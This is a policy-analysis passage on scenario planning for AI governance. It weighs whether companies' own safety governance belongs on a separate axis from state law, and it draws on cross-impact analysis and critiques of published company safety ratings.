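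Readers' attention is harder to save. In a two-by-two grid, the price of adding private governance is whatever the displaced axis would have taught.

Suppose the extra work and lost attention amount to a loss of 5. The axis then looks worthwhile at either correlation, since 10 and 40 are both larger than 5. But this assumes that thinking about mixed worlds lets a planner avoid the whole loss, and the planner may still not know which world is coming.

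In this example, a government with strong AI law must decide whether to hire its own testers for 20. If it hires none and developers are careless, it loses 100, or 300 in a more dangerous version. The table gives the average cost of three approaches.

| Correlation | Loss if developers are careless and nobody tests | Assume developers are careful | Always hire testers | Find out first, then hire only if needed |
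|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 30 | 20 | 2 |

At the low correlation, a government that had considered mixed worlds would hire testers and save 20, even if it never learned how careful the developers were. At a correlation of 0.8 and a loss of 100, hiring testers costs more than the risk justifies, so the axis changes nothing unless someone can measure private governance. If measuring is cheap, the saving is 8, which is still more than the axis costs. If the loss rises to 300, hiring testers saves 10 on average even at the high correlation, and measuring first would save 28.

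A high correlation is therefore not enough to reject the axis. A 10 per cent chance of a mixed world is worth preparing for if that world would be a disaster for the planner, whereas a planner with little at stake could reasonably ignore a 40 per cent chance.

### Why dependence is not redundancy

*The Futures Toolkit* tells teams to choose axes from independent categories. Read strictly, this would exclude private governance as a separate axis, since laws affect what companies do. Ritchey disagrees with people who treat any dependence between factors as bad modelling, and gives an example from Swedish planning for bomb shelters in the 1990s. One factor was where to build shelters, and it included the option of building only in the largest cities. Another was the aim of the policy, and it included the option of giving everyone in Sweden shelter of the same quality. Those two options contradict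 each other, so the factors are not independent. Removing one factor would have hidden a conflict the planners needed to see, between a feasibility study and a government programme.

A factor is redundant only if a planner can already infer it from another factor. Even if state pressure causes much of a company's caution, a planner who knows how strong that pressure is may still not know whether the company is cautious. The Government Office for Science accepted the same kind of dependence when it treated AI adoption and job losses as separate factors.

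Dependence does call for some care. A serious accident, for example, may make both legislators and companies stricter. A scenario writer who has already linked both to accidents should not also rule out strong law alongside careless companies. That would count the same influence twice, and Ritchey warns that such double constraints can remove possible combinations.

When factors influence each other, cross-impact balance analysis may work better. As Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or inhibits the states of the others, then look for stable futures. A future is stable if no factor is pushed more strongly toward another state than toward its current one.

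Suppose law pushes companies with a force of 1, towards caution if it is strong and towards carelessness if it is weak. Cautious companies reduce the demand for law, so they push the law towards weakness with a force of 1, while careless companies push it towards strength with the same force. Customers push companies with a force of 2, towards caution if they demand safety and towards carelessness if they don't.

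Although law and company conduct influence each other throughout, the only stable future is a mixed one. It has weak law and cautious companies when customers are demanding, and strong law and careless companies when they are indifferent.

The result reverses if cautious companies make a law more likely, perhaps by showing legislators which tests work. Then the only stable futures are those in which self-governance and the law are both strong or both weak. Evidence from other industries supports both assumptions, so a scenario writer should try each before ruling out any future.

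This method takes more work because influence can differ in each direction. Six factors with two states each need 120 scores, twice as many as Ritchey's comparisons. AI might help with this work. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a workshop on Germany's energy transition in which five simulated experts propose factors, state their reasons and challenge one another. Simulated experts may share mistakes, so people who know the industry should check the scores that matter most.

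### What the safety ratings measure

Planners need a measure of private governance to tell which future they are in. The Future of Life Institute's index is the most convenient because it comes out about twice a year. Seven experts grade each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey of the companies.

The index partly measures state governance. The institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own safety leadership. If a Chinese law raises a company's score, state and private governance will appear to rise together in the index, even if the company has done nothing beyond what the law requires. A planner would have to remove legally required practices from the score before using it for a separate axis.

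The index can also miss important changes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the reviewers complained that weakened promises at several companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet between the December and July editions, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and its overall score moved only from 2.67 to 2.66. The new policy's reports and outside reviews may have offset the lost promise for the reviewers, but a reader couldn't tell from the overall score that anything had changed. The July edition used evidence up to 3 June, so it also predates OpenAI's pauses in August and the White House Accord in September.

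*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, took a narrower approach, scoring 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest score at 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere had the lowest at 8. The median was 18.

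Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion. This score is a useful guide for setting the strong end of an axis. An industry at 54 per cent is plausible because at least one company has already made each of the commitments involved, whereas nobody has shown that a frontier developer would commit to everything the criteria cover.

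The study scores documents, so its scores don't reflect broken promises. For example, xAI committed to sharing test results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Anthropic's scores are based on the policy it had before February 2026. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which ranked third, and this is a reason to treat that score with caution.

Both ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI at the top but differ on who comes next. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's policy explains more fully how a disaster might happen and Google's leaves more to discretion. The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta because it also counts research, testing and what companies publish about their models.

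Neither rating gives the industry a single score, so the result depends heavily on how a planner combines the company scores. In the July index, the three leading companies average 2.3, all nine average 1.3, and the weakest scores 0.3. A hospital that buys only from a leading developer might use the average for the top three. The weakest company's score is more relevant to a danger that one careless developer could cause alone, such as releasing the weights of a model that helps people make weapons. Both ratings cover only developers, so a planner would need other evidence on insurers and customers, such as how many policies exclude AI or how many large contracts require an outside audit.

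### Is private governance one dimension?

A single private axis makes sense only if companies that do well on one part of private governance tend to do well on the others. The July index suggests that this is mostly true. When its letter grades are converted to numbers, the correlations between five of the six areas (risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing) all fall between 0.85 and 0.97. Current harms correlates less strongly with the other areas, at 0.60 to 0.79, which may be partly because Chinese law focuses on such harms.

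The policy scores from Stelling and colleagues are less uniform. Companies that score well on identifying risks also tend to score well on analysing them (a correlation of 0.91), but scores for analysing risks are much less closely correlated with scores for clear responsibilities and independent oversight (0.37). xAI and Google DeepMind both scored 22 per cent for identifying risks, but xAI scored 5 per cent for reducing them and Google DeepMind scored 27 per cent.

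Part of this contrast may come from the scoring method. An expert who grades a whole company may let a good overall impression affect every area, while a researcher who scores 65 separate criteria has less opportunity to do so. The data sets are also small, with nine companies in one and 12 in the other, so a few unusual companies can change the correlations substantially.

The clearest division is between kinds of risk. An analyst on an online forum scored 21 governance documents, including laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies, on how they covered 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant the document ignored the risk, 1 that it mentioned it, 2 that it set out specific measures, and 3 that it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

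| Document | Alignment and control | Security and conflict | Economic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind's policy | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| EU AI Act | 1.3 | 0.5 | Not reported |

Both company policies score higher than the most comprehensive AI law in force on alignment and security. They offer almost nothing on economic risks such as job losses, as expected, since a developer has little reason to limit its own market share or compensate the workers its models replace. No voluntary document scored 3 for any risk. One person assigned the scores, which do not show whether a measure works, and companies gain points for detailed promises that nobody can enforce.

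An axis labelled "private governance" would therefore hide a large difference. A better label would name the danger, for example "how strictly companies limit catastrophic risks from their models". A project about employment should probably not use a company axis, because companies' policies hardly address jobs. Where independent oversight matters more than the content of the rules, the planner could build the axis on verification alone.

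### Four ways to represent it

A separate axis is only one way to include private governance. The choice depends on what the scenarios are for.

| Form | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One combined scale from weak to strong governance | A short briefing in which AI governance is a side issue | Cannot show a mixed world |
| Two axes | Testing laws or policies that depend on how companies behave | Fills a two-by-two grid, or doubles the combinations in a larger set |
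| A choice between state, companies, both or neither | A large set of scenarios with many other factors | Has no room for degrees of strength |
| A branch that depends on the state | Forecasting and deciding what to watch | Needs probabilities that rest on little evidence |

A combined scale is reasonable if a transport ministry wants scenarios about self-driving lorries and needs only a rough idea of how tightly anyone controls AI. The scale becomes misleading when the ministry has to decide whether to rely on a manufacturer's own tests.

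Two axes suit a government drafting an AI law, since the grid gives each mixed world a full scenario. If the project also has to cover the pace of AI progress or relations with China, a single factor with four options may fit better. It covers the same four worlds in one line of the list of factors, and the writer can add an option for cloud platforms, which have different powers from developers. However, it may put a company with a modest safety policy under the same label as one that submits to a powerful auditor.

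With a branch, the planner first decides how strong the law is, then gives the probability that private governance is strong in each case. Suppose strong law has a 30 per cent chance, and private governance has a 70 per cent chance of being strong if the law is strong and a 20 per cent chance if it is weak. Strong law with weak private governance then has a probability of 0.09, and weak law with strong private governance has a probability of 0.14. A single correlation would not show which of these two combinations is more likely.

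Branches should allow for companies acting before the state. To study whether self-governance forestalls a law, the planner can start with what companies do and estimate how likely a law is afterwards. Ritchey's models make this easy, because the user can fix any factor and see which values of the others remain possible. The probabilities will be rough whichever comes first, so a team should record its reasons for each one and revise the probabilities when a law passes or a developer changes its policy.
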